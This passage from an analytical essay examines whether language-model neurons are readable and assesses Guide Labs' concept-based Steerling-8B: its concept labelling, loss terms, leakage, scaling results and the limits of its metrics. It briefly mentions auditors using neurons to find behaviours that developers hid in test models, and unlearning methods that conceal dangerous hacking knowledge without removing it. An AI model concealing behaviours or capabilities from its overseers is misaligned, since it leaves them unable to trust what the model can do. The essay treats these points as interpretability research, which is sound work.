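up to a cutoff rank r₀, and zero beyond it. The exponent β measures how quickly importance falls with rank. Take β = 2 and a cutoff of 100. The 50th feature has a clarity of 2² − 1 = 3. If the network gets about four times as many neurons, the cutoff doubles to 200. The 50th feature now has a clarity of 15, and the 100th feature has the 3 that the 50th had before. So if clarity of 3 is enough for a match, a network with four times as many neurons has twice as many clean features, and the ones it already had are cleaner. The less important features remain mixed, and there are more and more of them.

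This model assumes that a network always has more features than neurons, so it cannot be evidence for superposition. The measurements are evidence, but they seem to conflict with Cammarata's claim that larger networks have narrower neurons that people can recognise more easily. Part of the conflict may come from how Dravid and colleagues measure selectivity in language models. Cammarata describes a neuron that tracks a sense of righteousness when a bargain turns out to work better than the expensive alternative. People can understand that, but no small set of tokens expresses it, so the neuron would probably count as unselective. The vision results are harder to reconcile with his view. GPT-5.4 may have missed unifying shapes, as people missed the V for six years, but that alone would not explain why it missed more of them in larger models.

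It is still unclear whether the proportion of readable neurons rises or falls with model size. Applying the tests of Tigges and colleagues, which measure prediction, to the same model family at several sizes would help a great deal.

### Readable neurons, unreadable connections

Even if every neuron had a clear meaning, people might not be able to follow how a network uses them. In a language model, each neuron adds its output to the hidden state, and every neuron in a later layer takes a weighted sum of that state. So each neuron is linked to nearly every neuron in the layers after it. A model with 2 million neurons has about 2 trillion such links.

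Suppose a later neuron receives links from 1,000 earlier ones, each with a clear meaning. Half the links have a weight of 0.1 and half −0.1, and the neuron fires when the total exceeds 0.5. On a certain text, 50 of the earlier neurons are active with a strength of 1, 28 of them with positive links and 22 with negative ones. The total is 2.8 − 2.2 = 0.6, so the neuron fires. Removing any one of the 28 would lower the total to 0.5 and stop it from firing. Each of the 28 is therefore an equally good explanation of why it fired, and knowing what all 1,000 neurons mean doesn't help much. If one link had a weight of 0.6 and the others were zero, a single sentence could explain why the neuron fired.

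The AI safety researcher Jacob Hilton raised this kind of objection to Cammarata's essay, saying that understanding single neurons is not the same as understanding circuits. Hindustan Times reports that Nanda doubts readable neurons can guarantee a complete picture, because a neuron for pointed objects and one for socks might, when they fire together, be part of a plan to take over the world. Neurons are also only part of a language model. Dravid and colleagues note that some computation may run through attention, the part of each layer that moves information between tokens, or through directions that match no single neuron.

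How badly this limits a reader depends on whether a few strong links or thousands of weak ones usually determine what happens. There is some evidence that a few strong links do. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons describe a language model's computation as sparsely as sparse autoencoder features do, and used this to trace circuits directly through the neurons. Shone and Dunlap's results on factual knowledge are mixed. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, so the knowledge is spread out, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

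Cammarata expects size to help, because each neuron that people understand limits what its neighbours could mean, much as filled-in answers help with the rest of a crossword. He says this might be most of what interpretability needs, but labels the idea highly speculative. However, several algorithms can describe the same network equally well, whereas a crossword has one intended solution. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026), the LessWrong contributor testingthewaters recalls that interpretability was originally meant to anticipate harmful behaviour in untested situations, and regrets that outsiders cannot tell whether the neuron results apply to the leading laboratories' unpublished architectures.

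Partial reading already has practical uses. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) selected neurons by what activates them and what they add to the output, without training anything new. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, and they steered a model about as well as trained methods. They also helped an auditor find behaviours that developers had hidden in test models, and helped show that most methods meant to make a model forget dangerous knowledge about hacking appear to hide the knowledge without removing it.

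If the neurons of ordinary models are mostly readable, a developer who trains for interpretability may not need to replace them with a list of human concepts. Making each neuron depend on fewer others might be enough, and would constrain what the network can learn much less. If Dravid and colleagues' measurements are the better guide, most neurons in a large model would also have to be made readable.

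## Specifying interpretability: a language model built on named concepts

Guide Labs nevertheless compiled more than 33,000 human concepts and trained Steerling-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters, to express its predictions in terms of them. Gao and colleagues call this approach concept alignment and count it among five ways to build interpretability into a language model. Of the five, Sutton's objection applies most strongly to this one.

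### Concept bottlenecks and leakage

The design comes from work on images. In *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), Koh and colleagues graded arthritis from knee X-rays in two steps. One network predicted concepts that doctors use, such as bone spurs, from the X-ray. A second model then predicted the grade from those concepts alone. A doctor who notices a wrong concept can correct it and get a new grade. Koh and colleagues found that such corrections substantially improved accuracy, both on the X-rays and on a bird identification task.

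The explanation is trustworthy only if each concept's value carries the information its name describes and nothing else. The first network usually outputs a probability for each concept, and the exact probability can carry extra information to the second model. Researchers call this concept leakage.

*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) illustrates it with the task of deciding whether a handwritten digit is odd or even. Suppose there are only two concepts, "is a 3" and "is a 4". An 8 and a 9 are neither, so with yes-or-no concepts the second model could only guess which of them is even. But an 8 looks a little like a 3, and a 9 looks a little like a 4, so the first network might give every 8 a probability of 0.10 for "is a 3" and 0.01 for "is a 4", and every 9 the reverse. The second model could then tell them apart perfectly. It would treat a value of 0.10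 for "is a 3" as a sign that the digit is even, whereas a person relying on the concept's name would take it as a sign that the digit is odd.

*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures leakage as

leakage = H(answer | true labels) − H(answer | true labels and probabilities)

where H is the uncertainty that remains, in bits. If all the digits are 8s and 9s in equal numbers, the true labels leave 1 bit of uncertainty about whether the digit is odd and the probabilities remove all of it, so the leakage is 1 bit. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) calls this task leakage and distinguishes it from inter-concept leakage, where one concept's value carries information about another concept. There is an obvious case for tolerating leakage when the list of concepts is incomplete, since stopping it here would leave the second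 model guessing.

Rounding the probabilities to 0 or 1 would remove the leak in this example, but Mahinpei and colleagues concluded in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) that leakage may remain a problem even with rounded concepts. Describing each concept with several numbers instead of one recovers accuracy, but the extra numbers tend to leak more, according to *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025). Margeloiu and colleagues examined which parts of an image the concept predictions depended on, and reported in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) that the concepts did not correspond to anything meaningful in the input.

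All of this is harder for language. A few dozen concepts may be enough to identify a bird, but no list covers everything that helps to predict the next word. Guide Labs therefore had to let its model use information that no named concept covers, while keeping the model from relying mainly on that information.

### Three questions and five conditions

Madsen and colleagues want a user to be able to ask three things about any output: which parts of the input mattered, which topics or ideas were responsible, and where the output comes from. They define an input token's importance as the drop in the output's logit when a blank replaces that token. They define the concepts' importance as a list of contributions that, together with a residual, add up to the logit. To show where the output comes from, they list the training passages that the model represents most similarly to it, but they do not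 claim that those passages caused it.

A concept, in their sense, pairs a variable that the model computes with and a card for the reader. The card holds a short label, a one-sentence description and some characteristic words. An explanation in terms of such concepts has to meet five conditions:

- Nativeness: the variables take part in computing the output.
- Agreement: the explanation predicts, within a stated tolerance, how the logit will change when someone intervenes on the model.
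- Validity: the intervention puts the model in a kind of state that its training covered.
- Interpretation: each card accurately describes what its variable encodes.
- Coverage: the variables account for at least a stated share of the prediction, and the explanation includes the size of the rest.

Each condition has a matching change to training:

| Condition | Change to training | What goes wrong without it |
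|---|---|---|
| Nativeness | A layer of concepts on the path to the output | The model may hold a concept without using it |
| Agreement | An output that is a sum of contributions | Nobody can calculate a concept's effect in advance |
| Validity | Random blanks in the training text | Removing a word partly measures the model's reaction to strange input |
| Interpretation | Concept labels on the training text, and a loss for matching them | The variables have no human meaning, or carry more than their names suggest |
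| Coverage | Losses that shrink the residual | The residual takes over the prediction |

For concepts, nativeness and agreement are easy to achieve. In the toy language model with the hidden state (2, 1), the weights for "Paris" were 1 and 1, so the two entries contributed 2 and 1 to its logit. Both entries are on the path to the output, and setting the first to zero lowers the logit by exactly 2. The last step of an ordinary network therefore meets both conditions, although its entries have no stated meaning. So anything Guide Labs adds to the explanation of that step must come from interpretation and coverage, which depend on how good the labels are and how much of the prediction they cover.

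Madsen and colleagues also define inherent interpretability relative to a particular kind of explanation, a set of interventions, a tolerance and a coverage threshold. This makes claims of interpretability testable, which is an improvement on most uses of the term. But a buyer learns little from the label "interpretable" until the developer gives the tolerance and threshold, because a model could pass with a coverage threshold of 5 percent.

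### Labelling a trillion tokens

Training on concepts requires text labelled with concepts, and Guide Labs found no suitable list of concepts to use as labels. A dictionary of 40,000 frequent words cannot express "gradient clipping for recurrent networks". Lists drawn from sparse autoencoders have the weaknesses that researchers found when they checked the entries closely. According to Guide Labs' *Atlas*, lists made for one task, such as detecting sentiment, are too narrow for a model that also reads code and mathematics. The company therefore built Atlas, an automated pipeline that derives concepts from documents.

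Atlas first cuts 6.6 million documents into 44 million chunks of about 150 tokens, or 256 for code and mathematics. An open language model from Mistral then tags each chunk with short phrases about its subject, purpose and tone. For a passage about finding rare Pokémon, the tags include "video-games", "how-to" and "random-generation". The model produces about 14 million different tags, many of them near-synonyms.

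Another model converts each tag into a list of 768 numbers, so that tags with similar meanings get similar numbers, and a clustering program sorts the tags into 80,000 groups. "Missing pet" and "missing dog" should end up in the same group. The Mistral model scores how coherent each group is. About 17,000 fail, and the model writes a label and description for each of the rest. After several rounds of merging near-duplicates, more than 33,000 concepts remain. Guide Labs then trains a small classifier on 2.3 million of the chunks and runs it on the whole training corpus of about 11 billion chunks.

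The finished list has 33,732 entries, of which about 33,606 describe content. The rest cover roughly 80 tones, 38 kinds of demographic reference and 8 categories relevant to alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that the concepts mostly describe what passages are about, which limits what they can be used to explain. If a model is completing "17 × 23 =", the concept "multiplication" may well raise the logits of numbers in general, but no concept on the list explains why the model produced 391 rather than 381. A list of topics is better for finding out whether an answer about a loan drew on the applicant's nationality.

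The labels are also only roughly accurate. The Mistral model graded the pipeline's work from 1 to 5, including tags and names it had written itself. Guide Labs counts a grade of 2 or more as a success, but the grading instructions define 2 as weakly present or tangentially related. On chunks that the classifier had not trained on, its labels averaged 2.94, where 3 means moderately present. Human graders scored about 0.4 points higher on small matched samples, so the automatic grades are probably not inflated. Even so, Steerling-8B learned its concepts from labels that are often only partly right, and training rewards it for reproducing their systematic errors. Guide Labs also tested the concept names on people.

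*The FineWeb Concept Atlas* (Monson, 2026) describes a related public collection of 10 billion tokens, which an improved version of the pipeline labelled with 16,790 concepts.

### The concept module

In an ordinary language model, the hidden state goes from the last layer straight to the step that computes the logits. In Steerling-8B, it goes through a concept module first. A small network takes the hidden state and gives each known concept (each entry on the Atlas list) an activation between 0 and 1. Each concept also has an embedding, a learned list of 4,096 numbers. The module multiplies each embedding by its activation and adds the results to get the known part of the hidden state.

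A second small network does the same for 101,196 unknown concepts, which have no labels in advance and which the model is free to use for whatever helps. Storing their embeddings in full would take about 414 million numbers. The developers store them as the product of two narrower tables, which takes about 27 million. Whatever the known and unknown parts miss goes into the residual:

residual = hidden state − known part − unknown part

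The module passes the sum of all three parts to the final step.

The unknown concepts partly answer Sutton, since the network can still learn concepts of its own. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) reports finding one each for British spelling, "you" in six languages, typing errors and broken Unicode, the garbled characters that appear when software misreads text. But people have to name these concepts after training, as they do with the entries of a sparse autoencoder, and they run the same risk of choosing a plausible but wrong label. The advantage over an autoencoder is that the named variables are part of the model itself.

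Because the final step only multiplies and adds, anyone can compute each part's share of a logit separately. Suppose the text so far is "The striker scored a late" and the token in question is "goal". The concept "football" has an activation of 0.9, and multiplying its embedding by the weights for "goal" gives 2.0. The concept "match reports" has an activation of 0.5, and the same multiplication gives 1.0. The unknown concepts contribute 0.7 and the residual 0.1:

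logit = 0.9 × 2.0 + 0.5 × 1.0 + 0.7 + 0.1 = 1.8 + 0.5 + 0.7 + 0.1 = 3.1

Without "football", the predicted logit is 3.1 minus its contribution of 1.8, or 1.3. If someone sets the activation to zero and reruns the final step, the logit will be exactly 1.3, so the tolerance in the agreement condition can be zero for this kind of edit. The edit has to leave the residual unchanged. If a program recalculated the residual afterwards, the residual would grow by exactly the part that "football" had supplied, and the logit would return to 3.1.

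The model's choice of token also depends on the logits of the other tokens. Suppose the only other candidate is "winner", with a logit of 2.0, of which "football" contributes 0.45. The model gives "goal" a probability of 75 percent. Without "football", the logits are 1.3 for "goal" and 1.55 for "winner", and the probability of "goal" falls to 44 percent. If "football" had added 1.8 to both tokens, removing it would not have changed their probabilities, so a large contribution to one logit does not by itself explain a choice.

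Madsen and colleagues measure coverage by adding the absolute sizes of the known, unknown and residual terms and taking the proportion that is not residual. In the example it is 3.0 out of 3.1, or 97 percent. The named concepts alone account for only 2.3, or 74 percent. According to Guide Labs' announcement post, *Steerling-8B*, the concept module supplies over 84 percent of the contribution to each token. That figure combines known and unknown concepts, so a model could reach it while hardly using the named ones. Checking for this requires the known share on its own.

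"Bottleneck" is a loose term for this module. Because it includes a residual, its three parts always add up to the original hidden state, so it does not restrict the information that reaches the output when the model is in use. *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) described an earlier version with no residual, in which every prediction had to go through known or unknown concepts. Madsen and colleagues compared the two designs in a smaller model and kept the residual because the version without it was clearly worse at predicting text. This is direct evidence that requiring a complete set of concepts makes prediction worse, at least with this design. With the residual kept, the training objective has to keep it small.

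### Four losses and a leak

Steerling-8B trains on the sum of four losses. The language loss is the usual one for predicting hidden tokens, and it uses the output of the concept module. The other three are for interpretability, and each has a weight of 1.

The concept loss compares the known concepts' activations with the Atlas labels. The labels apply to whole chunks, so the loss first combines the activations of the chunk's hidden tokens into the probability that the concept occurs at least once:

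probability for the chunk = 1 − (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)(1 − a₃)…

With activations of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, this is 1 − 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.64. If the label is present, the loss for that concept is the negative logarithm of 0.64, about 0.45. But 100 tokens with an activation of 0.01 each give almost the same result, 0.63. The model can therefore largely satisfy a label without the concept being clearly active anywhere, which makes activations for single words less reliable than totals for a chunk. Madsen and colleagues report contributions by chunk. The labels list concepts that the classifier found, so a missing label does not mean that the concept is absent. The loss still pushes down the activation of every concept without a label.

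The reconstruction loss trains the unknown concepts to match what remains of the hidden state after subtracting the contribution the labelled concepts should make. A closer match leaves a smaller residual. During training, the module also leaves out the residual at random, 10 percent of the time at first and 30 percent later, so that the model learns not to rely on it.

The independence loss discourages the unknown concepts from repeating the known ones by penalizing any linear correlation between the two parts. A linear measure suits a model that adds its parts together, but it misses other kinds of overlap. For example, if one number is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability and another is its square, their correlation is zero even though the first determines the second.

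Nothing here directly stops a named concept from leaking. The activation for "football" can be 0.7 or 0.9 as well as 0 or 1, and the final step could use the difference to learn something unrelated to football. The main defence is teacher forcing, in which the module sometimes uses the true labels during training in place of the model's own activations. A label is either 0 or 1 and comes from outside the model, so it cannot carry extra information from the model. Some early concept bottleneck models used only true labels to train the second step, then gave it estimated probabilities in use. *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022) calls this the independent model. Madsen and colleagues thought that a language model trained this way would be unprepared for its own predictions, so they began with true labels every time and lowered the rate to half.

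The rate falls to zero in a later stage of training, which covers a further 150 billion tokens. The model has to work without labels eventually, but this removes the protection while the language loss is still adjusting the concepts. Guide Labs' four interpretability metrics measure how well the model detects concepts, how far known and unknown concepts overlap, how much of the output goes through the module, and whether a concept's most favoured tokens match its name. A leaking concept could score well on all four. Researchers could test for leakage more directly by using the leakage formula to compare how well the activations and the true labels each predict the next token.

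In a forum discussion of *Steerling-8B*, a commenter worried that training on labels could make the model appear interpretable while the concepts had no causal effect on its decisions. That can't happen for any concept with a nonzero contribution to the sum, because removing it changes the logit. But a concept could still affect the logit under a misleading name.

### A trained blank

Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model. During training, a special blank token replaces a random share of the tokens, and the model learns to predict the originals. It processes text in blocks of 64 tokens. It can predict each token using the whole block and all earlier blocks, and it can fill in a block's blanks in any order.

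Guide Labs chose this design partly because it provides the blanks needed for a valid removal test. For example, if replacing "France" with a blank in "The capital of France is" lowers the logit for "Paris" from 3.0 to 0.5, "France" gets a score of 2.5. The model can handle this input because it saw many passages with such blanks in training. An ordinary next-token model has no such blank unless its developers add one to its training. The concept module works with either kind of model, so a next-token model can still provide concept contributions even if it lacks valid input scores.

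Removing a word from a prompt has to remain a fair test after later training too. When the company taught the model to follow instructions, it put blanks throughout each conversation, including the user's messages. LLaDA, the diffusion model whose method it was adapting, puts them only in the final answer. If the company had copied this, blanks in a prompt might have become unfamiliar to the model again, and the test would no longer have been fair.

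In practice, Madsen and colleagues depart from the definition and use a method called Integrated Gradients, because replacing every input token in turn would take one run of the model per token. The method moves a token's embedding from the blank to the actual word in small steps and adds up how strongly the logit responds along the way. The model was trained only on the two ends, since no token has an embedding halfway between a blank and "France", although Madsen and colleagues describe the steps as states that it was trained on.

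If only one token moves at a time and the steps are small enough, the total equals the effect of replacing that token with a blank. The usual version of the method moves all the tokens together, and the total can then differ from that effect. Suppose "New" and "York" add 2 to a logit when both are present and nothing when either is missing. Blanking out either word lowers the logit by 2. If the network's response is the product of two signals that rise together from 0 to 1, moving both at once gives each word a score of 1, which is half the effect of deleting it.

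### Where the guarantees end

Madsen and colleagues do not claim an understanding of the entire model, and the part they exclude is most of it. Steerling-8B has 32 layers before the concept module, and those layers are as hard to follow as any others. The sum explains how an activation of 0.9 for "football" affected the output but not how the layers computed that value. Ismail and colleagues offer a partial remedy, which is to apply Integrated Gradients to a concept's activation and find the input words that raised it. This links words to concepts and concepts to output but does not explain the computation in between. Rudin's bird classifier has the same gap, because ordinary layers compute the similarities that it adds up.

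The gap matters most when the important decision happens early. If the layers before the concept module had already settled on a misleading answer, the module could correctly break each word of that answer into the topics it concerns, and a reader might see nothing wrong. The concepts describe the final hidden state, so they expose a bad reason only if it is still present there and a named concept covers it.

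The search for similar training passages doesn't meet its own definition, which requires the model's own representations. Madsen and colleagues say a similarity score is meaningful when it reflects those representations. Storing Steerling-8B's representations of 11 billion chunks would have meant running it on all of them, so the company used the representations it already had from the much smaller model that assigned the concept labels. To search them, a separate network with about 15 million parameters translates Steerling-8B's representation of its output from 4,096 numbers into the 1,024 that the smaller model uses. The results depend on which passages the smaller model represents as similar and on how good the translation is.

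When the developers tested the search with 1,000 chunks from the collection, it returned the original chunk among its top ten results 96.8 percent of the time. The queries were already in the smaller model's form, so the test covered the compressed index but not the translation. The search is probably still useful for finding documents to check a claim against. It cannot establish which page the model learned a falsehood from, and the company does not claim that it can.

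The third departure concerns steering, which means making the model write more or less about a concept without changing the prompt. Ismail and colleagues describe doing this through the sum, by changing the concept's activation and calculating the effect on each logit. Steerling-8B instead adds the concept's embedding, scaled to a chosen strength, to the hidden state at a chosen layer and at every layer after it. This changes what those layers compute, so a push towards "football" might also raise "match reports" from 0.5 to 0.8 and alter the unknown concepts and the residual. Once the model has run, the sum still breaks down the resulting logit exactly, but it could not have been used to predict that logit beforehand. The design therefore does not guarantee that the predicted and actual effects of this intervention agree, so their agreement would have to be tested.

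Steering away from a concept also needs a correction outside the sum, because subtracting the concept's whole contribution raises the logits of tokens it had lowered. For a concept about publishing, this promoted unrelated words such as "breakpoints", so Guide Labs subtracts only the positive contributions.

The first version of steering also failed on validity. At the end of the main training run, about a third of the concepts in a test never became active, however strongly the developers pushed them. Training had never included added embeddings. The developers then added four short training phases on 400 million tokens with labels for individual words. These phases rewarded the model for activating the added concept and for making its characteristic words more likely. Steering improved. Developers can repair other interventions in the same way, but they have to think of those interventions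 before users do.

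## Scaling experiments with concept-based models

Steerling-8B shows that developers can train an eight-billion-parameter language model with a concept module. But we can't tell from a single model whether the interpretability penalty grows, or the explanations get worse, as models get larger. Madsen and colleagues trained many smaller models to measure both trends.

The experiments compared four families of models. Two have ordinary designs, one that predicts the next token and one that fills in blanks, as Steerling-8B does. The other two add the concept module to these designs. Without the module, the networks ranged from 9 million to 5.7 billion parameters. All the models trained on the same web text with the same optimizer and learning rate, so any difference between a design with the module and the same design without it should come from the module.

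### From small runs to a forecast

A training run uses roughly 6 × parameters × tokens arithmetic operations. A budget of 3 × 10^19 operations could therefore train a model with 500 million parameters on 10 billion tokens, or one with a billion parameters on 5 billion tokens. For a given budget, loss is lowest at an intermediate model size, because a model that is too small cannot make full use of the text and one that is too large is trained on too little of it.

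At each of four computing budgets, Madsen and colleagues trained models of four to six sizes, fitted a parabola to the losses and took its lowest point as the best loss achievable with that budget. This gave them four points for each model family, and a curve through the points predicts the loss at larger budgets. The simplest curve makes the loss proportional to computing power raised to a fixed exponent. With an exponent of −0.06, ten times the computing power multiplies the loss by 10^−0.06, or about 0.87.

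That curve eventually reaches zero, which is impossible because nobody can predict text perfectly. A second formula adds a floor:

loss = floor + A / parameters^α + B / tokens^β

In Madsen and colleagues' experiments, computing budgets ran from 6 × 10^18 to 10^20 operations for the ordinary families and from 10^19 to 3.1 × 10^20 for the families with the module, about a 50-fold range in all. Only three budgets were roughly the same for both, and the largest of these was about ten times the smallest. Madsen and colleagues describe the experiments as covering three orders of magnitude of computing power, but the range passes a thousandfold only if it includes Steerling-8B, which used 7.6 × 10^22 operations and has no ordinary counterpart.

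### The penalty in prediction

| Family | Loss exponent (90% interval) | Fitted floor (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token | −0.060 (−0.062 to −0.058) | 1.86 (1.52 to 1.93) |
| Next-token with module | −0.070 (−0.072 to −0.067) | 1.19 (0.49 to 1.59) |
| Diffusion | −0.053 (−0.057 to −0.049) | 2.66 (1.95 to 2.84) |
| Diffusion with module | −0.072 (−0.075 to −0.069) | 1.94 (0.14 to 2.47) |

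Loss is measured differently for next-token and diffusion models, so only comparisons within a pair are meaningful. In their June post, Madsen and colleagues say that the interpretable models track the ordinary ones with the same slope and a small constant gap. The exponents don't quite fit that description, because their intervals do not overlap in either pair and the interpretable models improved faster. Each tenfold increase in computing power reduced the ratio of the interpretable models' loss to the ordinary models' loss by about 2 percent for next-token models and 4 percent for diffusion models.

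The penalty shrank within the measured range, which is better than the company claims. It cannot keep shrinking until the interpretable models are ahead, although their lower floors in the table suggest that it would. The module's three parts always add up to the original hidden state, so removing the module from a finished model would not change its predictions. Every model with a module therefore corresponds to an ordinary network that predicts equally well with fewer parameters. Ordinary training might fail to find that network, but the lower floors more likely come from the curve fitting.

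Madsen and colleagues attribute the steeper slopes to the list of named and unnamed concepts, which stays the same at every model size. In the smallest network, the concept module has 74 million parameters and the rest has 9 million, so the module makes up 89 percent of the total. Doubling a network's width roughly doubles the length of its concept embeddings but quadruples the size of each layer. The module's share therefore falls to 18 percent when the rest of the network has 780 million parameters and to 4 percent in Steerling-8B, and Madsen and colleagues project less than 1 percent at frontier scale. The smallest models use most of their computing power on concepts, which raises their loss and makes the curve steeper.

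This distortion could hide a growing penalty. Suppose the module's size raises the loss by 8 percent at the smallest budget, and this effect halves with each larger budget, while the constraint on what the model learns raises the loss by 1 percent at first, and this effect doubles each time. The total penalty is then 9, 6 and 6 percent at the first three budgets, which looks stable, but 9 and 16.5 percent at the next two. Nothing in the results suggests this is happening, but three shared budgets are too few to rule it out. Training ordinary networks at larger budgets would help, as would a concept list that grows with the network.

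The low penalty was also measured in a design with a residual, which lets information bypass the concepts. When Madsen and colleagues removed the residual from a network of 1.5 billion parameters, accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible ending to a passage, levelled off at about 31 percent instead of 36 percent. They kept the residual partly because they did not know how this loss would compound in larger models. Ismail and colleagues, whose design had no residual, had earlier reported that models performed almost identically with and without the concept module at three sizes, and called interpretability a "fixed tax". The trial by Madsen and colleagues makes that result hard to rely on.

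The only check on the forecasts was Steerling-8B, which used about 250 times as much computing power as the largest runs in the fit. From the small runs alone, the formula with a floor predicted a loss of 2.61 and the simpler curve predicted 2.25. The actual loss was 2.72. The formula with a floor missed by 0.11, which is small for such a long extrapolation. But at the rate loss fell in the small diffusion runs, lowering it by 0.11 would take about 1.8 times as much computing power, and more if the curve flattens. An error of that size could easily hide a penalty of 10 or even 50 percent in computing power.

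The check also covers only models with the module. It suggests that developers can plan such models in advance, but it doesn't show how well an ordinary network would have performed with the same data and computing power. Training an ordinary network as a control would show this directly. Steerling-8B's main training run took 320 graphics processors about three weeks, which is a lot of computing for a start-up to devote to a control but very little for a frontier developer.

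### Benchmarks

The company had no control, and compared Steerling-8B with open models of similar size. The first average below covers seven tests of common sense, knowledge and mathematics. The second covers six tests, most of them harder, run after the models were trained to follow instructions.

| Model | Training compute relative to Steerling-8B | Average before instruction training | Average after |
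|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 1 | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | about 2 | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | about 2 | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | about 2 | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | about 4 | 67.3 | 51.7 |
| Gemma 1 7B | about 5 | 60.4 | not compared |
| LLaMA3 8B | about 16 | 60.0 | 55.4 |

The six other models average 57.8 on the first set, so Steerling-8B is about 11 percent behind, close to the company's figure of 10 percent. On the second set it is 26 percent behind. Its lead over LLaMA2 and DeepSeek on the first set comes from one test of grade-school mathematics, where it scored 44.4, LLaMA2 13.1 and DeepSeek 17.4. Extra training on mathematics had raised Steerling-8B's score from 14.0. Without this test, Steerling-8B would average 52.9, LLaMA2 54.0 and DeepSeek 54.6.

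LLaDA is the most similar of these models, since it is also a diffusion model with eight billion parameters. It used about twice the computing power and scored ten points higher. That gap could come from the computing power, the data, the concept module or mistakes in training. Madsen and colleagues report two mistakes. They gradually increased the proportion of blanks until most of the text was missing, and the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by about a quarter from its peak. Their data also contained too little mathematics and code. Neither mistake was related to interpretability, so the comparison can't show how much the concept module lowered the score, if at all. It does show that a model with a concept module can be about as capable as good open models of its size from 2023.

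Small runs can evidently miss problems that affect both performance and interpretability. In trials with the 1.5-billion-parameter network, the schedule for the blanks, which later did the damage, had looked slightly better than the alternative. The small trials also did not reveal that the overlap between named and unnamed concepts would grow sharply in the last third of the full run.

### Whether the explanations improve

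Madsen and colleagues tracked their four interpretability metrics. Concept loss measures errors in detecting labelled concepts, and independence loss measures overlap between named and unnamed concepts. Concept contribution is the share of a logit that comes from outside the residual. Concept alignment is a language model's rating, from 1 to 5, of how well a concept's favoured tokens match its name.

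All four improved with more computing power in both kinds of model. The fitted curves explained 49 to 75 percent of the variation among the models (R²). Much of the rest arose because the same computing budget can go to a bigger network or to more text. When Guide Labs fitted size and text separately, the fits explained 62 to 94 percent. Detection and independence depended mostly on the size of the network, and alignment mostly on the amount of text, so a developer with a fixed computing budget has to choose which of these to favour.

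The table compares the two forecasts for Steerling-8B with its results after the main training run, after a further 150 billion tokens, and after instruction training. The forecasts are for the second of these points.

| Measure | Forecast from compute | Forecast from size and text | After main run | After further training | After instruction training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss (lower is better) | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
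| Independence loss (lower is better) | 2.157 | 0.624 | 1.907 | 1.546 | 2.863 |
| Concept contribution (higher is better) | 0.915 | 0.844 | 0.851 | 0.876 | 0.893 |
| Concept alignment (higher is better) | 3.870 | 3.967 | 3.730 | 3.770 | 3.810 |

Guide Labs reports that three measures came close to their forecasts and that independence was better than predicted. This is true of the forecast based on computing power alone. But the same post recommends the other formula because it fits the small models better, and by that formula independence was about two and a half times worse than predicted.

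Instruction training then raised the independence loss by 85 percent, to well above its level after the main run. Madsen and colleagues hypothesize that this may be because concepts appear differently in answers than in web text. They conclude that this stage maintained the model's interpretability, which is true of the other three measures but not of independence.

Alignment is the most persuasive of the four because the small runs did not train the models on it directly. In another trial, Madsen and colleagues varied how often training replaced the model's own concept activations with the true labels. Alignment reached about 3.7 when they kept doing this half the time, but stalled near 2.6 when they phased it out early. Prediction was equally good in both cases. This is good evidence for the main claim that developers can improve interpretability through their training choices. Even 3.7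 is a modest rating, since the instructions for the language model that gave it define 3 as tokens that partly represent the concept and 4 as tokens that mostly do.

Scaling trends also depend on the measure. Ismail and colleagues found that the later concept loss improved as models grew, but the module detected concepts about as reliably at every size, and each concept focused about as tightly on particular tokens.

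### What the measures leave out

The other three measures are closely tied to the training objective. Concept loss and independence loss are terms in it, and the reconstruction loss shrinks the residual, which raises concept contribution. A quantity that training pushes down will usually fall further with more computing power. It is still useful to know that these terms fell together with the prediction loss, because they could have conflicted with it more as the models grew. But lower values do not establish that people understand a larger model better.

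A more serious problem with concept contribution is that it counts unnamed concepts as much as named ones. The football example scored 0.97, with 2.3 of the logit from named concepts and 0.7 from unnamed ones. It would have scored the same with 0.1 from named concepts and 2.9 from unnamed ones, even though the named concepts would then have explained almost none of the logit.

The measure also ignores whether contributions cancel. Suppose the named concepts add 5 to a logit, the unnamed ones subtract 5 and the residual adds 1. The logit is 1, effectively all from the residual, but the score is 10/11, or 0.91.

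Even together, the four measures would not reveal that a model hardly used its named concepts. If the embedding of every named concept shrank almost to nothing and the unnamed concepts made up the difference, concept loss would stay the same because it depends only on activations. Alignment would not change either, because it depends on the order of the tokens that an embedding favours, which shrinking does not affect. Contribution would hold steady because the unnamed concepts would compensate, and the independence loss would fall towards zero because it measures covariance, which shrinks with its inputs.

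Steerling-8B is probably not like this, since training on the true labels gave it a reason to use its named concepts.

A concept loss of 0.002 is also less impressive than it sounds, because nearly all of the 33,732 concepts are absent from any given passage. If a passage has ten labels, a model that ignored the text and gave every concept the same probability, 10 in 33,732, would have a loss of 0.0027. Guide Labs also reports a detection score of 96.2 percent, which by the usual definition means that a passage containing a concept gets a higher activation for it than a passage without it 96.2 percent of the time. That is much better than chance, but if a concept occurs in one passage out of 3,000, about 114 of the other passages would on average score higher than the one that contains it.

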